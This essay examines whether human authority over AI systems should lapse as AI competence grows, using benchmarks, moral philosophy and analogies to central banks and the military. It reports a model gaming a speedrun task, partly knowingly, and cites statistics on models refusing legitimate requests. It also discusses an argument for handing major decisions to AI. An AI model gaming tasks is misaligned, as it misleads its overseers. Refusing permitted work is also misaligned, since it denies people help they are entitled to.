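Most research teams have no superforecasters, so an AI system that only matches the best human forecasters is probably much better than a team's chemist at predicting how long a regulator will take to approve a trial.

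She can sometimes consult a prediction market, though. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, notes that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Where a market exists, an overseer who copies its price may do as well as any AI system. But this helps her very little, because most of the team's questions, such as whether a laboratory's solvent will arrive by Friday, have no market.

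### Visual perception

AI systems are less reliable when they have to interpret images. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try, and reached 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

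The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions exaggerates the weakness. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the results do not show how often models misread an ordinary picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is less open to this objection because it set out to establish that ordinary humans could answer its 2,876 short visual questions, regardless of how the models did. The models still had consistent weaknesses.

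The reliability a laboratory needs depends on how it uses the system's answers. If the system reads 100 photographs of test tubes and each reading is used separately, 97 per cent accuracy means about three mistakes, and a bored technician might make more. If one synthesis depends on all 100 readings, and errors are independent, all of them will be correct only about 5 per cent of the time. Raz's test concerns how well the system conforms to its reasons over a run of decisions, so the same accuracy could be good enough for the first job and far too low for the second.

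### When human review helps

The team rarely has to choose between the chemist and the system, because she can check its work. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, but to worsen them when the AI was better, perhaps because people couldn't tell which of its answers to overrule. The experiments predate current models, but as models improve, more tasks fall into the group where the AI is better and adding people tended to make results worse.

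Review still helps when the reviewer knows something that the automatic tests leave out. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of their projects' conventions. Some of these rejections may have been wrong, but a project's conventions are partly a matter of coordination, so maintainers can have authority over them even if the AI system is the better programmer.

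Reviewers can also catch a system that does well by bending the rules. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to beat the human record for training a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Claude Fable genuinely improved the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, while two other leading models achieved nothing. But Fable also gamed the task, in some cases knowingly, and people had to do a lot of regrading to find out how much of the gain was real. The run is evidence that Fable exceeds its overseers at making code fast but still needs them to check its work.

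Studies of joint work are easily confused with studies of review. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to speed up a training script with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus reached in eight, so Fable was evidently more helpful. The comparison doesn't show how much the people contributed, which would require comparing each person-model pair with the same model working alone.

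Overseers may also ask a second AI system to do the checking, but this may not work well, at least for pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that call for intuitive visual reasoning. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. A second model is therefore quite likely to misread the chemist's photograph in the same way as the first, and a technician who glances at it for a few seconds may be the better check.

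### Where competence supports a lapse

If competence is all that matters, the evidence supports a lapse of human authority over working out proofs and over programming tasks that have a clear specification and good tests. In the laboratory, this would cover how to speed up a slow database query. If the chemist told the system to use an older method because she believed it was quicker, her belief would not be a good reason to comply, though her colleagues' reliance on that method might be. The same probably holds for forecasting, for teams without a superforecaster or a market price to copy.

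The evidence doesn't support a lapse of human authority over reading photographs, complicated work in a large body of code that the overseers know well, or deciding which research to pursue. The evidence on synthesis routes is less clear. The system does better on written tests, but they don't test the choice the chemist actually makes, so her authority may already have lapsed without anyone being able to tell.

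This list will soon be out of date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the prediction already looked much too cautious.

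The pace may still be rising. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

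Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found that progress had also accelerated unevenly, mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that fields where answers are harder to check may not have had the same speed-up. The list of tasks on which AI systems exceed their overseers may therefore grow fastest in the fields where it is already longest. Forecasting is a reason not to rely on this pattern, because professional forecasters' lead over AI systems nearly disappeared between spring 2025 and summer 2026.

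The research team's measurements soon go out of date. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a system tested six months ago had less than a third of the horizon of one released today. A comparison between the chemist and last spring's model is therefore weak evidence about the model the team uses now.

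## Whether competence settles questions of human values

People who accept that AI systems now write better code than their overseers often add that people will stay ahead for longer on questions of human values. If so, the research team keeps its authority over those questions for the same reason it loses authority over slow database queries, which is that the more competent side decides. But competence about values covers at least three abilities, and a system could be ahead of its overseers in one and behind in another.

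Predicting what people want, such as whether a volunteer would like to hear about a worrying test result, is one ability. Reasoning well about moral cases is another, and includes noticing that the result may also matter to the volunteer's sister. A third is being reliably disposed to act on the conclusion. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), calls the ability to recognise and understand reasons "analytical" competence, and the disposition to act on them "practical" competence. A person can have either without the other, for example by knowing what is right but not wanting to do it, or by reliably doing the right thing but being bad at explaining why.

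### Predicting what people want

Researchers often test how well an AI system predicts people's preferences by asking the system and a group of people to rate the same actions and calculating how closely the ratings correlate. A high correlation does not mean that the ratings match. If people rate the wrongness of four acts as 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a system rates them as 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect even though the system is wrong about three of the four. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, who found only weak agreement between ChatGPT and people when they used measures other than correlation.

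An average is also a poor guide to one person. The system may correctly estimate that 80 per cent of people want to hear about worrying results, but the team needs to know whether this volunteer is one of the other 20 per cent. People are not very good at predicting this either. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the research and found that relatives and others who make medical decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 per cent of the time. An AI system that had read a volunteer's correspondence might well do better. Of the three abilities, predicting what an individual wants is probably the one in which people should be least confident of staying ahead.

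### Noticing what matters

Moral reasoning starts with moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested this ability in eight models with 1,000 short invented cases, set among friends and family, at work, in society at large and among outsiders. The models listed the relevant features of each case, then repeated the task with a distraction added (an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history). The number of features they listed often changed, but the content stayed much the same.

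This tests stability, so a system that wrongly overlooked the volunteer's sister in every version of the case would still pass. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people for the claim that models do well on the cases without distractions. An AI model wrote the cases, so they may contain features that AI models easily detect.

A system that notices the same considerations may still reach different verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, showed models mildly emotional stories and pictures alongside moral dilemmas. They had removed any story that was upsetting enough to excuse someone from their usual duties, or that had a moral of its own. According to Zhu and Lazar, these distractions could shift the models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. The two findings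 are compatible, because a system could list the same considerations before and after a sad story but weigh them differently. The shift in verdicts matters more to the laboratory, because the system acts on its verdicts.

Written cases are also limited because, as Lazar notes, whoever condenses a real situation into fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of deciding what is relevant. In the laboratory, the fact that the volunteer has a sister might be on a family-history form stored among thousands of messages about solvents, and nobody will have copied it into the question. Lazar's group has tried to get closer to real life by annotating 190 first-person video clips, but it has no human results for comparison, and he makes no firm claims about how well models perform.

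### What the scores on moral reasoning mean

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests the moral reasoning of AI models on 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 weighted criteria for judging the answers. Some criteria require an answer to raise a particular consideration, and others require it to explain how two considerations bear on each other. The models, all from 2025, satisfied between 72 and 85.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding illegal or harmful advice, but between 26.9 and 65.1 per cent of those about combining considerations logically. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the best models at mathematics and programming, scored lowest on combining considerations. In one case, its answer missed that students who rely on an AI chess tutor may play worse at their next tournament.

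Scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general reasoning. This is some evidence that a system can overtake its overseers in coding without overtaking them in ethics. The evidence is not strong, because a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a sample of 14 models, and models that reasoned longer tended to satisfy more of the benchmark's criteria.

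Zhu and Lazar thought the test made models look worse than they were, because the philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays. They therefore asked models to write criteria too, for 100 of the dilemmas. The lists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, whereas the same models' essays had scored 68 to 72 per cent. One dilemma concerned a journalist who must decide whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4 noted that the journalist was a lifelong fan and might be biased, a point the philosophers had left out. But it missed their point that the rest of the band may be blameless.

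The figure of 89 per cent is good evidence that leading models know which considerations philosophers would raise, but much weaker evidence of good judgement, because a model earns credit for listing a consideration whether or not it would give it the right weight. Longer lists also have more chances to match, and in a related sample GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with the philosophers' 23. Small models did nearly as well as the leading ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which was already old and weak, scored 86.2 per cent and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either this kind of moral knowledge is easy to acquire or the test is too easy, and quite possibly both are true.

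Zhu and Lazar also had AI models rewrite the 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria that seemed too specific. The average score for the models' original essays then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the old criteria look unfair. One required an answer to describe the bad precedent that a patient would set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice, though a good answer might not mention precedents. But more general criteria are also easier to satisfy, so the higher score isn't obviously more accurate.

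There is no proper human score for the essays. The closest is a check on 30 of the dilemmas, for which *MoReBench* had experts write high-quality answers of about 500 words. Those answers averaged 0.53 in one group and 0.55 in another, out of a possible 1. The sample is small, but philosophers evidently do not do this task perfectly, so a model's 70 per cent should not be read as falling short of a perfect human standard.

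Lazar thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. This is plausible for written cases. In his group's first study, which had only twelve cases, blinded judges rated the models' analyses at least as highly as people's, although the models did somewhat worse when the cases contained irrelevant detail. Tests of what AI systems can say about a dilemma therefore provide little support for the belief that they lag behind on values.

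### Knowing and doing

Studies of what the systems do offer more support for it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) collected responses to 1,290 invented requests for help getting round a rule. The rule was fair in the control cases, but in the rest it did not deserve compliance, for instance because the body that imposed it had no right to, because it was unjust or absurd, or because the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Across 18 versions of leading models, the models refused or deflected 75.4 per cent of the requests in which the rule did not deserve compliance, yet they engaged with the reason against the rule 57.5 per cent of the time. If both figures describe the same set of responses, then in at least about a third of them a model discussed what was wrong with the rule and still declined to help.

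Some of those refusals may be defensible. A model can't check a stranger's story, and it will give much the same answer to everyone who tells it, including people who made it up. But caution doesn't explain the differences between developers. Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule was fair, while Grok tended to help either way. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing fair rules from unfair ones. He attributes the refusals to training rather than a lack of ability, which seems right because the models could often discuss the problem with the rule. Still, a system that defends every rule isn't distinguishing legitimate authorities from illegitimate ones, which is a bad sign if it is supposed to recognise authority.

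Reliable conduct also requires consistent values. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 100 "ladders", each consisting of seven versions of a statement in which one desirable feature becomes steadily stronger, such as from protecting a few animals of a rare species to protecting all of them. The models compared each version with the same unrelated statement 20 times. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The best models met this standard in 70 to 80 per cent of comparisons between a ladder and an unrelated statement, and the average was 59.5 per cent. Yet the models could tell which of two versions from the same ladder was better about 97 per cent of the time.

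The standard is strict because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as failure. If the six steps on a ladder were independent, a model would need to get each step right more than 96 per cent of the time to score 80 per cent overall. Nobody has given people the same test. Choosing between statements also isn't the same as acting.

When models had time to reason, they averaged 89 per cent on ladders about life and species, but only 43 per cent on religion and 39 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, the models' values are least stable on matters where people disagree and often want to decide for themselves. Lazar regards coherence as essential because it lets others predict what a system will do in untested situations. A team that knows how its AI system ranks two risks today needs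 some assurance that the system won't reverse the ranking when the worse risk grows.

### Taking an expert's word on morality

Developers may well close these gaps. If an AI system then judged moral questions better than anyone on the research team, the team would still have to decide whether to take its word. Few people would hesitate to take a chemist's word for a melting point, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with settling a moral question that way.

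In a 2009 example from Alison Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that it is. Even if Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, she doesn't understand why. She will have no idea what to think about leather or eggs, and when she turns down a steak, she won't be doing it for the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks that this understanding matters morally, and that people usually can't get it just by taking someone's word.

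This objection applies much more to accepting verdicts than to taking advice. If the friend explains how farms treat animals and Eleanor follows the argument, she gains the understanding she lacked. A patient AI adviser could be very good at giving such explanations. But Lazar warns that current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a moral problem, so an argument that convinces the team may have played little part in the system's verdict.

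Other philosophers defend moral deference. In David Enoch's example, a man tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later, while his friend tends to judge them correctly from the start. Enoch thinks the man should go by his friend's judgement when the next war begins, because other people will suffer if he gets it wrong, and he should not put them at greater risk in order to work out the answer himself. The argument resembles Raz's case for letting a more reliable authority's directives replace one's own weighing of the reasons. Enoch's argument is persuasive where others bear the risk. It also supports deferring to whichever side is more reliable, so it could require an AI system to defer to the team this year and the team to defer to the system in five years.

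Enoch's example works because the friend has a track record, but the man judges that record by his own later opinions. Sarah McGrath argues that moral experts are hard to identify because we usually have nothing independent to check them against. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but to test a moral expert we generally have to compare the expert's verdicts with our own, which assumes that we are already reliable.

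The same difficulty affects tests of AI systems. Blinded ratings measure whether people like an answer, and *MoReBench* measures whether it contains what philosophers thought it should. In a society of slaveholders, a system that recognised slavery as wrong would probably do badly on both. Such tests can show that an AI system has caught up with people, but they would tend to count any further progress as error. Better evidence might come from informed critics who were convinced by a system's arguments and still agreed with it years later. Even then, researchers would need to rule out that the system had simply been persuasive.

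### The doctor and the patient

Being the better judge of what is best does not always give someone the right to decide. Suppose the volunteer, who is a singer, receives a diagnosis after her odd blood result. Surgery would give her a 95 per cent chance of surviving for five years, but with a one-in-five risk of ruining her voice. Drugs would give her a 90 per cent chance and leave her voice unharmed. (The figures are invented.) Her doctor understands the disease far better than she does, so she should believe what the doctor tells her about it. Suppose also that the AI system reliably forecasts that she would be happier in ten years if she had the surgery. She understands all this and chooses the drugs.

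Nobody may operate on her. Under the independence condition, neither the doctor nor the AI system has authority over her choice, even if it is a mistake, because deciding for herself what happens to her body and career matters more than picking the better option.

The condition only denies authority to other people, however. It doesn't explain why her refusal should bind an AI system that helps run the clinic. Her refusal binds the system because the system already has a reason not to treat people against their will. It will conform to that reason best by following her decision, however little she knows about medicine, because her refusal is what makes the operation wrong. This argument doesn't assume a duty to obey, since the system had that reason before she said anything. The normal justification thesis therefore gives her authority over the system without any comparison of skill. Even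 a system that could predict her answer perfectly would have to ask her, because she doesn't give consent until she actually agrees.

A patient is entitled to refuse treatment because the life in question is hers. Philosophers often call this kind of entitlement standing. If human authority over values rests on standing, it does not lapse when AI systems get better at moral reasoning, just as patients did not lose the right to refuse treatment when medicine improved.

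Competence still matters in two ways. The singer needs accurate information, so a system that hid the risk to her voice would effectively take the decision away from her. And if she were unconscious and had left no instructions, someone would have to predict what she would have wanted. Her family should then seriously consider the prediction of any system that did much better than 68 per cent.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the independence condition holds. If the singer were fifteen, reasonable people would disagree about whether her parents could insist on the surgery. Raz accepted, Placani notes, that there may be no common scale for comparing a better outcome with the value of deciding for oneself, and that in such cases it is "undetermined" whether a person is subject to authority. Placani considers this a serious problem because Raz also requires that subjects be able to know whether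 an authority is legitimate. An AI system advising the family might likewise forecast both outcomes accurately and still be unable to determine who should choose between them.

### Choices that affect other people

The singer's decision mainly affects herself, but most of the value questions in the laboratory are about other people. Suppose the team is deciding whether to run a process whose fumes could reach the nursery that shares its ventilation. The chemist may want to decide for herself how much risk is acceptable, but that matters very little compared with the danger to the children's lungs, so the independence condition gives her almost no protection. If the AI system judges such risks better than she does, her wish to decide for herself is not a good reason for her view to prevail.

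The nursery's staff and the children's parents have the strongest claim to a say. Unlike the singer, none of them can settle the matter alone, because they may disagree with one another and the laboratory's work matters too. Democratic theories of authority are designed for this situation. On these theories, people should have an equal say, however wise they are, because they disagree about risks and about whose interests come first. An AI system with excellent moral judgement would therefore have a good claim to be listened to, but no claim to decide.

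The chemist's authority therefore depends on her office. She answers to her institute, the institute answers to regulators, and the regulators answer to a government that voters can remove. As long as this process is honest, her instructions keep their authority, even after the AI system becomes better than she is at moral philosophy. If the institute concealed the fumes from the regulators, she could no longer claim to speak for the people affected, even if the system's judgement was poor.

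This defence of human authority is weakest when the people affected have no say. The nursery's children can't vote, and neither can animals or people not yet born. Voters can follow a perfectly fair procedure and still treat all three groups badly. The children's parents will probably look after them, but nobody has the same motive to look after a wild animal.

### The argument for handing over major decisions

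*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about morality and change their minds in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, wrote it as a personal guest post while visiting Forethought, a research organisation. One reason given is that developers can build such systems with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution had no such aims when it produced people. Bentham's Bulldog also expects the systems to be more intelligent than people and able to decide quickly when technology is changing too fast for human institutions. The essay adds that almost every past society did things that now look monstrous, so it would be suspicious if ours were the exception. The possible errors it lists include neglecting the suffering of wild animals and, in future,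 of conscious computer programs.

Bentham's Bulldog does not propose a handover now, and would first want strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other goals. The systems should also be excellent at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and coherent, with a record of good decisions on smaller matters such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog thinks Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president, although its decisions might be better than most presidents'. The results from the ladders also suggest that present systems fall short.

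The essay gives two replies to the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people: voters already hand most decisions to elected representatives, and human control might disenfranchise far more conscious programs than there are people. It also suggests a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI systems manage the rest of space. Voters can remove their representatives, which weakens the comparison, although the essay does say that an early handover should ideally include a legal process for taking power back. The argument from numbers assumes that programs are conscious and that AI systems would treat them better than people would, and both are open questions.

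Another worry is that whoever builds the systems could use the handover to seize power. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading AI systems from different companies to agree before anything happens. This would protect against one company's private agenda, but would help less against a moral error that all the systems had picked up from similar training.

Many people would prefer to take the AI systems' advice and keep a human veto. The essay argues that giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess. But we know that Carlsen is better because he wins, and moral questions have no equivalent test. A weaker judge's veto can also be worth having when one bad decision would be disastrous and the two judges make different mistakes, as the calculations about costly coding failures showed. An irreversible decision about the whole future would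 be such a case.

A better argument against the veto is that people would use it to block the moral reforms they most need. A parliament of slaveholders with a wise AI adviser might have corrected many of its other mistakes but kept its slaves. Anyone who bases human authority on standing has to accept that people with the right to decide will sometimes use it to do terrible things.

People also disagree about what a morally excellent AI system should try to do. Bentham's Bulldog wants it to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a compromise among reasonable human values. Lazar calls a system built to follow a demanding view of moral truth a "loving machine god", and says that it should terrify anyone who doesn't share the view. He compares very powerful AI to the state. Liberals limit the state's power and expect it to justify its actions in terms that the people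 subject to it could not reasonably reject, rather than trying to give it the correct view of the good life. On this approach, being right about morality would not be enough to give an AI system authority over people who reasonably disagree with it.

Lazar himself raises a difficulty with his approach. It counts some permissible but unpleasant views as reasonable, such as a strict libertarianism under which people need only leave one another alone. Such a view may be tolerable in a neighbour, but it seems a low standard for something as powerful as a state.

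The two sides need not disagree about the singer. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems that reason better than people to recognise what is valuable about letting people govern themselves, so they would presumably leave her treatment to her. The dispute is over decisions whose victims have no voice, where a majority may be badly wrong and a better judge might correct it. Even in those cases, Bentham's Bulldog offers people a reason to transfer power and wants them to test the systems first. Finding the argument convincing would not give a system the right to take the decision for itself.

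## Technical decisions that contain value judgements

If people's claim to decide questions of value doesn't depend on their skill, and AI systems are getting better at technical questions, the obvious division is for people to choose the ends and AI systems the means. Bruce Schneier's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) divides the work in roughly this way. Schneier would want the most accurate tool to decide whether a tumour is cancerous, but he thinks people should settle questions such as immigration policy, where values conflict. He suggests that once people have worked out the rules, machines could apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

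Technical decisions often include a value judgement that nobody has made yet. Even speeding up a slow database query, which looked like a clear case for leaving the AI system alone, can involve one. Suppose the quickest fix is to copy the volunteers' health records to a faster server that other groups also use. This would save the research team 20 hours of waiting a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking the records. The fix is worthwhile only if a leak would be less bad than about 20,000 hours of waiting, or ten years of one person's working time. The system can't settle that comparison by knowing more about databases.

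### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. The best-known argument about it is older than the term, and comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
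3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner supports the fourth premise with two examples. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison, but less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

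Rudner's argument threatens the division between ends and means because it puts value judgements inside the technical work. Everyone agrees that values help to determine which problems scientists study, but they make that choice before the research begins, so it fits the division. Under Rudner's argument, scientists still can't treat wanting a drug to be safe as evidence that it is, because values affect only how much evidence is enough.

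### A 3 per cent chance of harm

Suppose the team must decide whether to approve a new compound for a trial. Approving it brings a benefit *B* if the compound is harmless and does harm *C* if it is harmful. Rejecting it brings neither. When the chance of harm is *p*, approval is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC* on average, so the team should approve the compound if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*).

If approving a safe compound has a benefit of 1 and approving a harmful one has a harm of 19, approval is worthwhile only when the risk of harm is below 1/20, or 5 per cent. With a harm of 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. The AI system estimates the risk at 3 per cent, and its estimates are perfectly calibrated, which means that 3 in every 100 compounds it rates at 3 per cent turn out to be harmful. The expected value of approval is then 0.40 if the harm is 19 and −2 if the harm is 99. Someone therefore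 has to decide how bad the harm is compared with the benefit before the estimate can show whether approval is worthwhile.

A system that approves the compound anyway in effect treats the harm as less than about 32 times as bad as the benefit is good. It may do so without identifying this as a value judgement, and the team may miss it too.

Better forecasts would reduce the problem. If the system could sort the compounds into those with a 0.1 per cent risk and those with a 60 per cent risk, both weights would give the same answer for every compound. But perfect knowledge would not remove every value judgement. Even if the team knew for certain that a compound would cure 1,000 patients and blind one, they would still have to decide whether to approve it.

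So the lead chemist can keep authority over part of a single decision. She may have nothing to add to the estimate of 3 per cent, but she and the people she answers to still have the right to set the threshold. In that case, "approving compounds" is too broad a category for deciding whether her authority has lapsed, as "coding" was.

### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. He imagined a scientist testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded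 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

A research team might want exactly this from an AI system. The system would report 3 per cent, and the team would set the threshold. Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties, one being that it looks nothing like ordinary science. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

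Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 per cent. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, gives a better reply: uncertainty about a probability can be incorporated into the probability itself. If the system assigns equal probability to the risk being 2 or 4 per cent, it can report 3 per cent, along with an estimate of how much that figure will change as more data comes in.

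Douglas (2000) gives a stronger answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She points out that scientists make many of the risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators relied on for years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted.

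A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless may make dioxin look safer than it is, while treating them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved this, because the livers of rats on higher doses showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise. Interpreting the results also meant choosing whether to assume that dioxin was harmless below some dose. Countries that assumed this allowed about 100 times as much dioxin as countries that assumed no dose was safe. Officials who receive only the final estimate can't see these choices.

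MacGillivray thinks analysts can handle such choices by using several models, showing how much the results depend on each assumption, and putting values into a separate, explicit analysis of the decision. He also mentions the political objection to Douglas's approach that scientists have no special right to weigh social consequences for everyone else. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (Henschen, 2021) likewise argues that Douglas has refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who objected that the argument is ambiguous between deciding what to believe and deciding how to act.

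MacGillivray's method seems workable for the rat livers. The pathologists could have reported two totals, one with the borderline growths and one without, and regulators could have seen whether the difference mattered. The method becomes much harder to apply when an analysis contains hundreds of such choices.

Jeffrey's and Levi's replies help less with an AI system that acts on its own estimates. A team that receives only a forecast can decide how much each possible error matters before anything happens. But when a system plans a synthesis, judges it safe enough and runs it overnight, no person makes that decision before it acts, so the system needs some way of weighing the errors itself.

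The argument does not apply to all technical work. Douglas accepts that values have little role where there is almost no chance of error, or where an error would have no effect outside the research. A theorem that a proof checker has verified meets the first condition, but planning a synthesis rarely meets either.

Tests of AI systems can also involve value judgements. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which researchers used machine learning to predict people's life outcomes and got low scores. If people wrongly conclude that lives are unpredictable, social policy may be less effective. The opposite mistake could lead governments to trust algorithms that harm the people they are meant to help. Similarly, the number of test results the team should demand before trusting the system's safety estimates depends on what would happen if those estimates were wrong.

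### Central banks

Many governments already set policy goals themselves and let experts choose how to reach them. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has *goal independence* if it may choose the goals of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has *instrument independence* if it may choose how to reach its goals. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set out its goals precisely.

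Central banks are given control over their instruments partly because politicians are tempted to overheat the economy before an election. Debelle and Fischer argued that a bank should not also control its goals, because reducing inflation quickly usually means a longer or deeper recession. How much unemployment to accept for lower inflation is a value judgement. West Germany's central bank was among the most independent in the world, and by Debelle and Fischer's figures the country lost output worth about 3.6 per cent of GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell in the early 1980s, compared with about 1.8 per cent in the United States.

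An inflation target doesn't settle the trade-off between inflation and jobs unless it also specifies how quickly the central bank should bring inflation back to the target after a shock. A central bank that is free to set its interest rate can therefore make a decision about jobs while appearing to make only a technical one.

In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (2017), Debelle, by then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, concludes that the distinction has stood up well. In Britain, for example, inflation stayed above target from mid-2010 to mid-2012, yet people kept expecting it to fall. He concedes that for rich countries the case rests mostly on assertion, since nobody knows what would have happened without independent central banks.

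He also describes cases where the distinction became harder to maintain. After the financial crisis, some central banks cut interest rates almost to zero and then bought assets on a huge scale. These purchases began to resemble government fiscal policy, and may have shifted more wealth between groups of people than ordinary rate changes do. Governments also gave central banks the goal of financial stability without saying clearly what it meant, so the banks had to decide part of the goal themselves.

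Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that officials whom voters can't remove should not make major choices about a society's values or about who gains and who loses. He also argues that legislators should give these officials goals clear enough for the public to monitor. By these standards, ordinary interest-rate decisions are mostly acceptable, although they always help some people more than others. Large asset purchases in pursuit of a vague goal are harder to defend.

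For the research team, an instruction such as "Keep the yield above 80 per cent" is like an inflation target, because anyone can check whether the system has met it. "Keep the laboratory safe" is more like financial stability, because the system would have to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety.

### The right to be wrong

Democracies also expect their armed forces to obey civilians who usually know less about war than generals. The political scientist Peter Feaver says civilians have a "right to be wrong". In his view, officers may be better at identifying a threat and planning the response for a given level of risk, but only civilians can decide how much risk society should accept. In terms of the compound, generals estimate *p*, and civilians decide how bad *C* is.

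The right to decide does not come from expertise, so having better generals doesn't weaken it. The generals should give honest advice, even when nobody wants it, and then carry out any lawful decision.

But civilians can't always leave the choice of means to the military. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy ordered the US Navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to know exactly how the navy would stop a Soviet ship that refused to halt. By most accounts, the navy's chief, Admiral George Anderson, resented this as interference in naval business. McNamara was right to ask, because disabling a ship, though a matter of seamanship, might have started a nuclear war that week.

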